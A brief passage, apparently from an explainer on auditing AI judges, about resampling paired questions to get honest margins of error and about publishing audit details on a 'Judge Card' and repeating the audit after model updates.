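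The test assumes that the items are independent. If each question supplies both a right and a wrong answer, the 400 items come from only 200 questions, and a judge's uncertainty about one question can affect both of its items. The operator should then calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, not single items.

Weng and colleagues recommend publishing the audit results on a "Judge Card" that also lists the model version, output format, number of reruns and audit date. The operator needs to repeat the audit if the model or its instructions change, because an update can alter both the noise floor and the judge's response to the cue.
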